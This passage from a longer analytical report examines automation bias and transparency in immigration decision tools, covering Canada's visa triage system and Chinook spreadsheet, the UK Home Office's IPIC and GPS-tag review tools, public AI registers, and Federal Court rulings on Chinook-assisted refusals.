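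One of IRCC's quality checks makes the inference less certain. Every day, the department gave officers 10% of the Tier 1 applications to review in full, without telling them that the model had found the applicants eligible. If 1,000 applications arrived in the same proportions as in the Chinese pilot, about 360 would reach officers with eligibility approved, another 40 would be Tier 1 files in the quality check, and about 610 would be files that the system did not approve. An officer who guessed that the system had set aside a file with no approval would be right about 94% of the time.

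She still would not know whether the file was in Tier 2 or Tier 3, or had matched an officer-written rule. She might be able to tell if IRCC gave her files from a single bin rather than a mixture. Das and colleagues found little in the assessment about how the tiers work or how routing affects results, so it is unclear which arrangement IRCC uses for visitor visas.

An officer who knows that the system set a file aside could reasonably be a little more cautious. IRCC describes the tiers as levels of complexity, but some of the officer-written rules screen for likely ineligibility, and Laferrière and McPherson called the automatically approved applications "low-risk". As with any flag based on information already in the file, the officer may count the same fact twice.

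### What the daily check shows

From the launch of the pilot to February 2020, officers in the daily check agreed with the model's approvals 99% of the time, according to Nalbandian. IRCC uses the check to monitor the model, but it also shows how officers treated strong applications that lacked an approval. They found almost all of these applicants eligible, so the missing approval did not lead them to refuse people with obviously good files.

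An officer's suspicion is most likely to change the result for borderline applicants, whose evidence is mixed and whose files the model was supposed to keep out of Tier 1. The quality checks that IRCC describes publicly compare officers' decisions with the system's approvals. They do not test whether officers refuse more people in Tiers 2 and 3 than they would if the same files had reached them another way.

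The check is better at finding omission errors. In a batch of 10,000 applications with the same proportions as China's, the system would approve the eligibility of about 4,000 people, and officers would check 400 of them. If officers disagreed with the system in 1% of those checks, they would find four people in the sample ineligible, which would imply about 40 in the whole tier. Some of those 40 might be the officers' mistakes rather than the model's.

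Outside the sample, nobody is likely to find such errors, because officers are told not to revisit eligibility. Nalbandian worries that this instruction encourages complacency, and that officers who hear about the 99% figure may trust the system even more. Hiding the analysis does not help, since officers rely on the approval itself.

Summaries can also influence an officer who never sees an application's tier. IRCC's triage tools create notes for officers from the case database. In a notice about the tool for visitor records, which are applications from people already in Canada, IRCC says these notes summarise basic information about the application. They save time, but someone has to choose which facts to include. An officer with a long queue may pay more attention to those facts than to others she would have to look up.

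### A hidden flag leaves fewer traces

An officer who does not know about a flag cannot mention it in her notes. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple notation of whether automated triage played a part. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, said she had seen language about risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of cases. One would expect few mentions whether triage had no influence on officers or influenced them without their knowing the source.

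Even a complete override log would reveal almost nothing about commission errors that the sorting caused, because officers can override only a result they can see. For visitor visas, that result is the approval of eligibility. The log can record when an officer reopens a Tier 1 approval and refuses the applicant, but an officer who approves someone in Tier 3 has no recommendation to override.

The missing information probably exists in the system's audit trail. For work permits, IRCC says the trail records every decision or recommendation and the version of the system that made it. If the visitor-visa records are as detailed, IRCC could match each applicant's tier to the officer's decision while still hiding the tier from officers. Outsiders cannot do this audit because they cannot see the records.

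### The department's case and its critics'

IRCC says its tools help applicants and cannot hurt them, because they only speed up approvals. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before use. Applications that a tool does not approve receive the same full review as before, and IRCC says officers go on to approve most of those for visitor records. Its internal handbook on automation, which Laferrière and McPherson presented in 2019, includes the principle "Officers should be informed, not led to conclusions".

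These are reasonable precautions, but the department's descriptions of its tools are not always consistent. It told New Canadian Media that the tools do not make or alter decisions, perhaps meaning final decisions, but it states on its website that they make "some decisions" in routine cases. It also told the minister that it uses no "intelligent automation", which it defines as using AI for learning and decision-making, but its 2023 reply to Parliament lists the visitor-visa system as one that uses AI.

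Petra Molnar, a researcher at York University's Refugee Law Lab, told Daily Hive that a system trained on past decisions can perpetuate the bias in them. IRCC replied that employees continuously check that the results are consistent with full human reviews. This does not address her objection, because if officers used to be too strict with some group of applicants and still are, a model that copied them would pass the check.

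Tao raises a similar concern about the rules that officers write. In testimony from February 2022 on openparliament.ca, he said that the rules combine the experiences of officers in different offices, each with its own prejudices, and had very little legal oversight. IRCC says that lawyers vet the rules, but outsiders cannot judge how well because the rules and much of the testing are secret. In his thesis, Tao adds that the department's public explanations leave out how officers use the tools.

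Ziaie Moayyed makes the most direct claim about automation bias, that officers who receive a high-risk file start searching for reasons to refuse it. She cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend an average of under two minutes on each temporary-resident application. That average includes routine files, which can take under a minute. But even if 40% of files took 52 seconds, as in the Chinese pilot, and the overall average were two minutes, the other files would average less than three minutes each. Officers working that quickly would have good reason to rely on any hint about a file, though the figures do not show that they do.

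Lawyers at Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argue that a tool can do more than assist even when a human signs the decision, because triage, case summaries and refusal templates affect which files get attention and how officers organise their reasons. Their criticism concerns the whole process, so it would apply even if no officer knew about the tiers.

### What applicants wrote on Reddit

Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto also studied how applicants understand the system. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, and the researchers read the three that dealt specifically with visitor visas. These contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160.

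People in these discussions tried to work out how much money was enough, whether a US visa would help, and how long they would wait. One woman wrote that IRCC had refused visitor visas for her parents and brother. She later became pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth, and feared that another refusal would count against them in future. The researchers contrast such accounts with the assessment's conclusion that the system has little effect on people's rights. They also argue that the assessment neglects the harm waiting can do, and that an explanation that satisfies an auditor may be useless to an applicant.

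The study is good evidence that some applicants are confused and anxious, but not evidence about officers. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and the collection lacks deleted posts. Posters rarely mentioned algorithms, and nobody outside IRCC knows which tier their applications were in. Applicants were probably guessing about bank balances long before 2018, so the gap between official accounts and their experience might be just as wide without software. At least one of the quotations seems to be about a work permit. New Canadian Media reported that the researchers had compared the assessment with thousands of posts, which is true of the whole collection but not of the part about visitor visas.

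### Tools without an assessment

The table lists the tools for which IRCC gives a reason for having no completed assessment.

| Tool | What it does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorization | Gives some travellers final approval automatically | IRCC developed it before assessments were compulsory |
| Visitor visas, applications from inside Canada | Assigns files to officers | It makes no decision or recommendation |
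| Study permits | Assigns files to officers | It makes no decision or recommendation |
| Returning seasonal farm workers from Mexico | Assigns files to officers | It makes no decision or recommendation |
| Work permits under the Global Skills Strategy | Assigns files to officers | It makes no decision or recommendation |
| A spreadsheet aid, apparently Chinook | Gathers application details in one place | Assessment in progress |

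The travel authorization, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada, is one of IRCC's most automated tools. It is exempt from assessment because an earlier version of the federal rules covered only systems that a department developed or bought after April 1, 2020 (Government of Canada, 2021). The Chinese and Indian visa models also predated that cutoff, but IRCC assessed them anyway. It released the assessment on January 21, 2022 (Open Government Portal), and announced three days later that it was extending the system to the rest of the world. By then, IRCC had already used the system on more than a million applications (IRCC, 2022).

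The exemption for study permits may matter more. In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why the approval rate for French-speaking African students had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. That finding does not implicate the triage tool, but the tool determines which officers see which students' files, and IRCC says that an applicant under 21 with complete documents and no adverse information on file could count as less complex. An assessment would at least have to address whether this sorting treats some groups differently.

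### The current rules

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* now requires a department to publish an assessment before it puts a system into use, and to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. It has since published more assessments, including one for study-permit extensions in November 2025.

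The department has also published an AI Strategy, which it says formalises its existing approach. The Manitoban's *AI use in immigration processing* reports that, under the strategy, officers still make final decisions and the department promises to monitor tools for bias. When New Canadian Media asked about the Toronto study, IRCC cited this strategy, its assessments and the public AI Register as evidence of transparency. It also noted that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask the department to reconsider.

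An applicant can learn from a register of systems that IRCC sorts visa applications automatically, but not how it sorted hers. If she somehow found out that the system had misclassified her file, she could challenge a refusal, but Ansari says there is no formal way to challenge the classification itself.

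## Freedom-of-information documents and public registers

Canadian departments must publish assessments of many of their screening systems, though these may contain little information. In the UK, by contrast, campaigners and lawyers obtained papers about the Home Office's main tool for immigration enforcement under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a public body's records, subject to exemptions. The papers include staff manuals with details that impact assessments usually leave out, such as which buttons an officer can press and how long they have to change a decision.

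### What IPIC does

The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool uses "business rules" and no machine learning. The rules include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. IPIC then recommends an enforcement action for the people who remain and lists them in order of priority.

The fullest account is in Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office*, a complaint by a London charity that campaigns on privacy and technology. It identifies rules for six kinds of work:

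- preparing people for removal from the UK
- acting on failed applications to the settlement scheme for EU citizens
- moving people on immigration bail to digital reporting
- managing people who report to Home Office centres
- tracing people who have absconded
- referring people to other public bodies, which may charge them for health care or stop their benefits

The ministry lists 17 categories of personal data that IPIC uses, including nationality, past detention, criminal record, signs of vulnerability, and data from GPS tags.

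Suppose a man on immigration bail reports to a Home Office centre every two weeks. The Home Office has told inspectors that IPIC's recommendations include "detention on reporting", which means detaining someone who arrives for an appointment. If it recommended this for him, an officer would find his name in a list and open tabs about his family, his vulnerabilities and any barriers to removing him. The officer could then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. Accepting it would not detain him by itself, because staff must still enter the action in a separate case database.

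IPIC also influences whose files officers look at. Under some of the rules, staff can filter the list by age or nationality, and the ministry's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights.

### How the documents came out

The Home Office piloted IPIC in 2016 and tested a live version in October 2018. Privacy International says the first public mention was in a 2021 inspection report. But its complaint quotes the Home Office's reply to an inspection that ended in January 2019, and that reply already mentions IPIC. Either way, the public could learn of IPIC only from remarks in documents about other subjects.

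In November 2021 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for documents about the tool and received heavily redacted assessments and no training materials. Privacy International sent a seven-part request on October 18, 2023, and the ministry again refused to release the manuals. The charity complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK and settles disputes about freedom of information.

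The Home Office responded only after the ICO issued a formal notice. On October 1, 2024, almost a year after the request, it released redacted manuals and the full list of inputs, which it had previously withheld, arguing that the list would help people evade immigration control. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) allowed the ministry to keep the remaining redactions, which cover many of the filters, the menus of reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and details of the actions IPIC recommends.

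### What the manuals show

Officers must give a reason, usually from a menu, when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this pushes officers towards acceptance because accepting is less work. The experiment with 2,784 people makes this plausible, since participants corrected an AI less often when correction took more effort.

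The difference in effort may be smaller than the charity suggests. The menu of reasons for removals includes "reason not listed", and adding an explanation is optional. Officers who reject a recommendation must also update other databases so that IPIC does not suggest the same person again, but accepting one creates work too. Under the digital-reporting rules, for example, staff must then set the person up on the new system. Which choice is quicker probably depends on the rule and on who does the follow-up work.

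The ministry says that it collects reasons for rejection to find faults in the rules or data. This is sensible, but it provides no information about mistakes that officers miss. Suppose IPIC wrongly recommends action against 100 people and officers notice 30 of the mistakes. The staff who maintain the rules receive 30 explanations and none for the other 70 cases, which look the same in the records as correct recommendations that an officer checked carefully. If a different fault caused those 70 mistakes, the staff might never learn about it.

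The time limits are also unequal. Under the rules for removals, tracing absconders, digital reporting and people who report to centres, officers have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. But under the rules for EU citizens, both kinds of decision take effect when the next weekly batch arrives.

Suppose officers accept 800 of 1,000 recommendations and reject 200. Over the next 20 days they come to doubt 40 acceptances and 40 rejections, spread evenly over the period. They reverse all 40 rejections, but can reverse only the 10 acceptances they doubted in the first 5 days. Acceptances rise to 830, even though officers doubted as many acceptances as rejections.

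The shorter period may have an innocent explanation, since staff need to know when they can act on an acceptance, and nobody is waiting to act on a rejection. A long period for changing a rejection might even make an unsure officer more willing to reject. But an officer who realises on day eight that she accepted too quickly can no longer record this in IPIC. She may still be able to stop the action through another system, but IPIC would still count her as having agreed with it.

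The ministry keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data that IPIC stored with it. An auditor could later count the acceptances but could not use IPIC to see what the officer had seen. The main case databases would still hold information about the person, but staff may have changed it since. Allegheny County, by contrast, kept the scores that its hotline workers saw.

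Evidence about individual cases is scarcer. In a statement published by Privacy International when it announced its complaint, Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. The manuals would lead one to expect this, but his statement does not show whether the officials had read the files. His firm had searched its clients' Home Office records for mentions of IPIC, but the public version of the complaint hides the results. *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, published by Privacy International, lists the manuals among the documents anyone can download, but not the firm's analysis.

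### The Home Office's reply

The ministry told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a person reviews them before any decision affecting a migrant, and that staff are encouraged to reject inappropriate ones. It also said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ICO accepted this description, but it was deciding whether the ministry could withhold documents, so it did not need to test how officers behave.

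The absence of targets is good, because a target for acceptances would put direct pressure on officers. However, in the manual for referrals to other public bodies, the ministry asks managers to alert the team that runs the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International found no definition of "too many" and describes no similar instruction about acceptances. A sudden rise in rejections is a reasonable sign of a faulty rule, but this check will not reveal the fault if officers accept the rule's recommendations.

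Under a better safeguard in the same manual, managers check samples of both accepted and rejected cases before approving them. Croydon's visa managers had time to check little except the decisions that went against the rating. For IPIC as a whole, the ministry says it examines a random sample of data from a rule or feature every year, but it has not said whether this includes how officers responded.

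The ministry told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling, which in data protection law means using automated processing to evaluate things about a person. That is hard to reconcile with its own assessment of IPIC's privacy risks, in which, according to Privacy International, it had accepted that the tool does involve profiling and could have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The ministry's description of IPIC is therefore weak evidence of how the tool works, and weaker evidence of how officers use it.

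Better evidence probably exists, because managers can produce reports of all activity under each rule for periods of up to six months, and IPIC records whether officers accepted, rejected or held each recommendation. None of the seven parts of Privacy International's request asked for totals of these decisions, so the ministry did not refuse to provide them in response to that request. If officers accepted 99.9% of recommendations under one rule and 70% under another, the difference would suggest where to look for deference, although an agreement rate would not show whether officers defer.

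### The tool for GPS tags

The Home Office developed a related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, for people on immigration bail whom it tracks by GPS. Most of them face deportation, often after a criminal conviction. The ministry reviews their tracking every three months, and on November 7, 2022 it began using the tool to recommend an outcome. It carried out 1,768 of these reviews between May 22 and August 14, 2023, and says it used the tool in every one.

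An officer enters information about the person's health, compliance with bail conditions and prospects of removal. The tool adds a "harm score" based on the offence, then gives a green or red result. Green means the person should exchange the ankle tag for a handheld device that tracks them and requires a fingerprint scan several times a day. Red means the tag should stay on.

The tool cannot recommend that tracking should end, even though officers are supposed to consider that too. If officers changed half of the red results to green, they would appear to be using independent judgment, but everyone would still carry a tracking device. An agreement rate covers only the options the software offers, so it would not show whether officers had considered any others.

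The harm score also sets a minimum time on each device. A score of at least 400, which usually corresponds to a six-year sentence, puts a person in the second-highest tier, with 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on the handheld device. The ministry calls these periods indicative. Privacy International found instructions in the manuals for officers to check that the minimum period had passed, but none to question the score itself.

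The tool can also write the officer's reasons. Its standard text for a green result includes the words "I have decided it is proportionate", and officers have instructions to add the text by hand if the software fails to produce it. Like Chinook's ready-made refusal grounds, the sentence is not evidence that an officer weighed anything. The manuals contain no standard text for ending tracking.

It is unclear whether the ministry still uses the tool. In April 2024 it told Duncan Lewis that it was not using such a tool, and that September it told Privacy International that it had stopped in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool made reviews more efficient. The charity says this conflicts with a letter from May 2024, in which the ministry told another law firm that officials had entered a client's details into a support tool. But the charity has hidden the date of that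 client's review, which may have been before August 2023. The ministry's bail policy from January 2025 still mentions a decision support tool, though this could be leftover text.

### The complaint to the regulator

On August 18, 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO that both tools break data protection law. It argues, among other things, that the Home Office does not tell people about the tools and that human review may sometimes be too weak to count as human involvement. The law restricts decisions with serious effects on people when a machine makes them alone, so the second argument depends partly on whether officers really judge the cases. The charity's evidence, which concerns the design of the tools and the guidance for staff, supports the concern about weak review but does not establish how often it happens.

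The charity asked the regulator to stop the ministry from processing personal data with either tool. That month, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's web page about the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, showed no outcome.

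In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, a border watchlist called Helios. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* reports that for about a year the ministry had no effective process for officers to report wrong information, and that the ministry acknowledged some officers may not have known how to report it. A low number of reported errors can mean that officers had no practical way to report them. IPIC's menu of reasons for rejection at least gives officers a way to report errors.

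### Whether openness would help people evade enforcement

The Home Office's case for keeping the rest of IPIC secret holds only if some people would look for the information, learn from it how to lower their priority, and be able to change or invent the relevant facts without officials noticing. The resulting harm would also have to outweigh the benefits of disclosure.

Anything the ministry releases under the Act is effectively available to everyone, including organised criminals, and some people would plausibly look for information to exploit. The ministry gave the ICO specific examples of such information, but the ICO could not publish them without revealing the information itself, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing the examples were.

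Privacy International argues that knowing what IPIC recommends would not help anyone manipulate it, because this would not reveal how it chooses people or how much weight each factor carries. This is a good argument for disclosing the kinds of recommendation. It is less convincing for disclosing the rules, because IPIC includes and excludes people according to set conditions. Someone who learned that a condition excluded people from a removal list would not need to know any weights to try to manipulate the system.

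People also cannot change many of the facts that IPIC uses, such as their date of birth or a past conviction. They could move house or make a false claim about their health, and the Home Office worries about "spurious claims". But some of the most useful information is already public. The Home Office's own guidance explains that a pending asylum or human rights claim is a barrier to removal. And someone who reports a real illness after learning that serious illness matters is not cheating.

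Privacy International sees a contradiction in the Home Office's position, because people could gain by manipulating IPIC only if it affected the decisions that matter. The Home Office can reasonably answer that officers review only the people IPIC recommends, so someone who stayed off the list could avoid attention even if every officer was careful. But this means IPIC can change what happens to people without any officer deferring to it. The Home Office therefore understates the tool's importance when it says that IPIC "merely" suggests which cases to handle first.

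The ministry also has a security argument that disclosing the filters could reveal enforcement operations before they happen. If people of one nationality knew that the ministry was choosing passengers for a flight next week, some might stop reporting. The risk should fall after the flight has left, unless the ministry regularly uses the same filters.

The ICO considered all the remaining redactions together and decided that the public interest favoured keeping them secret. But disclosing different facts about the same tool carries different risks, roughly as follows.

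| Fact | Help to someone avoiding enforcement | Use to an applicant or auditor | Released for IPIC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the tool exists | Almost none | Asking whether it affected a case | Yes |
| What it recommends | Little, since the ministry's powers are public | Knowing which decisions to examine | In part |
| Its inputs | Some, where people can change or invent them | Finding wrong or sensitive data | Yes |
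| Its thresholds and filters | Potentially a lot | Testing whether the rules are fair | Mostly no |
| Its agreement rates | Almost none, if the totals are large | Finding rules that officers rarely question | No |

The GPS tool illustrates the difference. In October 2023 the Home Office refused to explain the tool's harm score, saying that this could harm immigration control. But the score relates to a past offence, which nobody can change, and the Home Office included a table of scores and periods in its January 2025 bail policy. The tool also has secret limits on how often a person can fail to charge the device before it counts as a breach. The case for keeping those limits secret is much stronger, because someone who knew them could repeatedly let the battery run out without reaching them.

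Apart from the tool's existence, agreement rates are the least risky facts to release, and they are among the most relevant to automation bias. Detailed reasons for rejection would need more care because they might show which claims persuade officers.

### Secrecy beyond IPIC

*Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, describes similar secrecy across the UK immigration system. It covers IPIC, summaries of asylum interviews, a border-risk programme called Cerberus, and a tool that marks possible sham marriages red or green. Chiusi found that officials often cite national security when they refuse requests, and that in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* quotes his complaint that the public cannot even learn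 whether Cerberus uses fixed rules or machine learning.

Chiusi wants the government to list its AI tools in a public register, strengthen freedom-of-information law and define national security more narrowly. A narrower definition would probably not have helped with IPIC, because the ministry relied on the exemption for immigration controls. Open Rights Group's *New report* says that redactions leave the released documents "meaningless". That is too strong for IPIC, whose redacted manuals revealed the unequal rules for accepting and rejecting recommendations.

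The Home Office responded to the October 2026 report by saying that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a summary of a Guardian article. The department also said that it regularly evaluates its tools and plans to publish updated results, which could be valuable if they include how often officers correct the tools.

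Welfare agencies also keep such information from the public. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the UK's benefits department went to court to try to withhold details of the data risks of a model that profiled about a million people in a year.

### What public registers reveal

A register could make some of these requests unnecessary, because the agency would publish basic facts without being asked. The UK has a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which Privacy International urged the Home Office in 2024 to use. The template covers how a tool fits into a decision, what training staff receive, and how people can appeal. An agency can describe what officers are supposed to do, but the template does not require it to report how often they reject the tool's output or whether they are right to do so. Canada's register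 has the same gap.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems. Under a government-wide policy from April 2025, they must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, adequate training and a way for people to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

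The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the border agencies, has used the definition to keep several tools out of this category. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, the policy presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but DHS said that some of its tools were not, because it did not fully rely on their output. This seems to be the wrong test, because an agency can consider other evidence and still use the output as a principal basis for its decision.

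One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department says the tower only reports that something it was trained to detect is present. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. The example is strong because agents can check whether an alert was correct, but they have no alert to check when the tower misses someone.

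Froude also argues more generally that people cannot review an AI's output without it influencing them. The evidence does not support so broad a claim, since Utah's judges hardly changed their decisions when they saw a strict recommendation. But the evidence does not support the department's assumption that human review prevents undue influence either. ICE, part of the same department, roughly halved its releases by changing what its software recommended.

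The inventory includes a claim about officers' behaviour, but the department does not have to support it with data. If the department says its staff do not rely too heavily on a tool, it can avoid the assessment that might have tested that claim. IRCC's low scores for its triage tools depended on a similar assumption.

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, most of which the public will be able to search. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries in that section omit the description of a system's inputs and the summary of its effects on fundamental rights. The Act has separate rules on human oversight, but neither part of the database has a field for how often officers follow or correct a system. A tool like IPIC might not appear in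 either part, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

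## Written reasons and what courts can see

An applicant may never learn how software sorted her file, but if an officer refuses her, she will usually receive some written reasons. She can use them to answer the officer's concerns in a new application, or to argue in court that the officer misread the evidence. A judge can compare the reasons with the file. Having to write reasons may also make the officer reconsider, although experiments on accountability give only mixed support for this.

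Canadian courts review visa officers' decisions using the test from *Vavilov*, a 2019 ruling of the Supreme Court of Canada. A judge starts with the officer's reasons and asks whether the decision shows "justification, transparency and intelligibility" in light of the law and the facts. The judge does not reweigh the evidence, so a refusal can stand even if the judge would have approved the application. In *Haghshenas*, a work permit case, the Federal Court (2023) listed further rules that favour visa officers. The applicant must show that the decision was unreasonable, courts presume that the officer considered all the evidence, and brief reasons are enough. The reasons include both the refusal letter and the officer's notes in GCMS, the department's case database.

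Suppose an officer refuses the dressmaker because of weak ties to Ghana and writes nothing about her 2019 visa. A judge could find the refusal unreasonable because the old passport shows that she visited Canada and went home on time. The judge would not need to know that the software had failed to match her new name to the old visa. But the usual remedy is a new decision by a different officer. Unless someone corrects the record, that officer may receive the file with the same wrong mark.

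### Grounds and causes

The written reasons an officer gives to defend a decision may differ from what caused it. Suppose 200 applicants have equally weak family ties, and software flags half of them at random. Officers refuse 40 of the 100 flagged applicants and 15 of the other 100, citing weak family ties every time. The flag has added 25 refusals, but all 55 refusal letters cite a true fact and a lawful ground. A judge might uphold any of these refusals, and nobody could identify the 25 applicants whom officers would have approved without the flag.

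Judicial review tests whether an officer can justify a decision, and she may have a good justification for a refusal even if its cause was poor. A flag may also have drawn her attention to a real problem. But an agency's win in court shows only that its officer could defend the refusal. She might have approved the application if she had not seen the flag.

### What officers see in Chinook

Most of the Canadian cases concern IRCC's Chinook tool. *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021) describes the tool based on the court file from one of the first cases. IRCC officers and technical staff built it in Microsoft Excel because GCMS loaded slowly in offices abroad, and began using it in March 2018. At first, they developed it without legal oversight. IRCC's web pages about processing applications did not mention it until 2021.

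Chinook copies details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from GCMS. Assistants can add short summaries of a person's finances and travel history. The deciding officer is supposed to review everything and check that she agrees with the summaries, but Chinook does not record whether she opened the documents. An officer who relies on a summary that leaves out the dressmaker's earlier visa could make an error even if there is no risk flag.

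The spreadsheet can also show risk indicators and keyword alerts. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that experienced officers choose them. Some of the indicators and alerts flag a trend or a particular concern, while others identify applications that may need a quick decision, such as those for weddings and conferences. The department withholds the keywords because it believes they could help people commit fraud. Chinook does not use AI, but automation bias can still occur because an officer can give too much weight to a keyword alert as easily as to a machine-learning score.

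Officers choose Chinook's ready-made refusal grounds from a list in its "notes generator". According to Meurrens, in *Chinook*, officers see a message that the screen does not replace reviewing documents and that they should write their own note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons. This is good advice, but officers may not follow it, since the word "Verify" had no effect on the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Choosing a sentence from a list also takes less thought than writing one, so the generator may weaken one of the main benefits of having to give reasons.

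IRCC has officers delete the spreadsheets every day, after they copy their reasons and any indicators or keywords into GCMS. Andie Daponte, the IRCC director who described the tool to the court, said keeping the spreadsheets would create privacy risks and staff would have to redact them heavily before any release. These concerns are legitimate, but the spreadsheet is also the best record of what the officer had in front of her, and IRCC could have kept it internally for audits.

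Balakrishnan reports that the refusal rate for study permits rose from 34% in 2018 to 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. A government lawyer advised Daponte not to answer when opposing counsel asked whether Chinook was the cause. The increase is weak evidence against the tool, because overseas study-permit applications had more than tripled between 2011 and 2019, which may have changed the mix of applicants, and the pandemic disrupted 2020. Chinook was optional, so comparing officers who used it with those who did not might have been more informative, but Daponte could not confirm how many officers used it.

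### Ocran and Haghshenas

Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, applied in October 2020 to study business administration at a college in Calgary, where an uncle had paid her deposit. The officer refused her for two reasons that seem to conflict: the uncle funding her studies was too remote a connection, and her family ties to Canada made it doubtful that she would leave.

After Ocran went to court, the government disclosed that the officer had used Chinook, and it filed Daponte's affidavit about the tool. She learned from the affidavit how Chinook worked in general, but she could not learn what the officer's spreadsheet had shown about her because it no longer existed.

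Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, calls *Ocran* a test case in which IRCC hoped a judge would approve its use of Chinook, but says it did not get that approval. Ocran's lawyer asked the court to disregard the affidavit and focus on her application. The Federal Court dismissed her case in 2022 because it found no reviewable error in the officer's decision and no unfairness. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that the judge did not decide whether the missing spreadsheet made the court record incomplete.

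Christian thinks interest in Chinook distracted many lawyers from another part of the ruling. The judge expected Ocran to show enough money for her whole two-year course, about C$58,000, although IRCC's guidelines required proof for only the first year. This may have mattered more than the Chinook spreadsheet for her and for many later applicants.

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada, argued more broadly in 2023 that a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning had replaced human input. He learned even less than Ocran had. According to Prehar, nobody briefed the court on how Chinook worked, and the government did not rebut Haghshenas's claims about it. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled input for the decision, although IRCC says that Chinook contains none.

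The judge considered this irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to review it. Doing anything else would "elevate process over substance". The officer had also given fairly specific reasons. Haghshenas had forecast a first-year profit of more than C$540,000 without evidence of any clients, and his plan included no warehouse for the equipment. The judge found these concerns reasonable and dismissed the case.

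The approach makes sense as a way of deciding whether a refusal is lawful. If the reasons fit the evidence, it would be odd to cancel a decision merely because the officer read the application in a spreadsheet. But an officer who makes the decision can still be affected by automation bias. IRCC later told Parliament that the court had confirmed that the use of Chinook was irrelevant. That is roughly what the judge held about the legal test, but he had no evidence about how Chinook affects officers in general and made no finding on it.

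Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the case more narrowly. In their view, a general objection to Chinook will fail, but an applicant can still succeed by connecting the tool to a specific error, such as overlooked evidence. They find the same approach in *Raja*, another 2023 case. There, the applicant's argument about Chinook failed because he had no evidence that it had caused the officer to miss anything important.

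### When stock phrases fail

Two applicants did better in June 2023 by challenging the officers' reasons. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. Justice Grammond held that officers may use such phrases, but that a judge must be able to see that the officer considered the facts of the case. He found these reasons illogical and set the refusal aside.

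Grammond reached a similar view of the reasons in *Khosravi*, where a woman had explained in detail why she wanted to change careers. The Federal Court found that the officer seemed to have picked out a few facts and then produced reasons by ticking the matching boxes. Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused this. He warned that if a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application, the decision may well be unreasonable.

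Courts can also uphold refusals written in stock phrases. Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal applied for a work permit to join his wife and daughter in Canada. The officer refused him in a few standard sentences, one of which said he had no significant family ties outside Canada. He had a father and a sister in India but had not mentioned them in his application. In *Dhaliwal*, the Federal Court (2025) upheld the refusal because the officer could hardly discuss evidence he had not been given.

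The outcome seems fair, but it means that written reasons protect applicants least when they submit little evidence. An officer's stock phrase may visibly contradict a detailed study plan, but it will fit an application with almost nothing in it. A flag may have the most influence on these thin files, because the officer has little other evidence to weigh against it.

### Mehrara

Fatemah Mehrara, from Iran, had run a production business that closed during the pandemic, and wanted to take a management degree in Canada before starting another. She applied with her son. The officer refused both applications because he or she doubted that the degree was a logical step in her career, and thought travelling with her child weakened her ties to Iran. In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court (2024) set the refusals aside because she had answered the doubt about her career in her study plan, and the officer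 had not explained why her son's presence counted for more than her husband staying in Iran.

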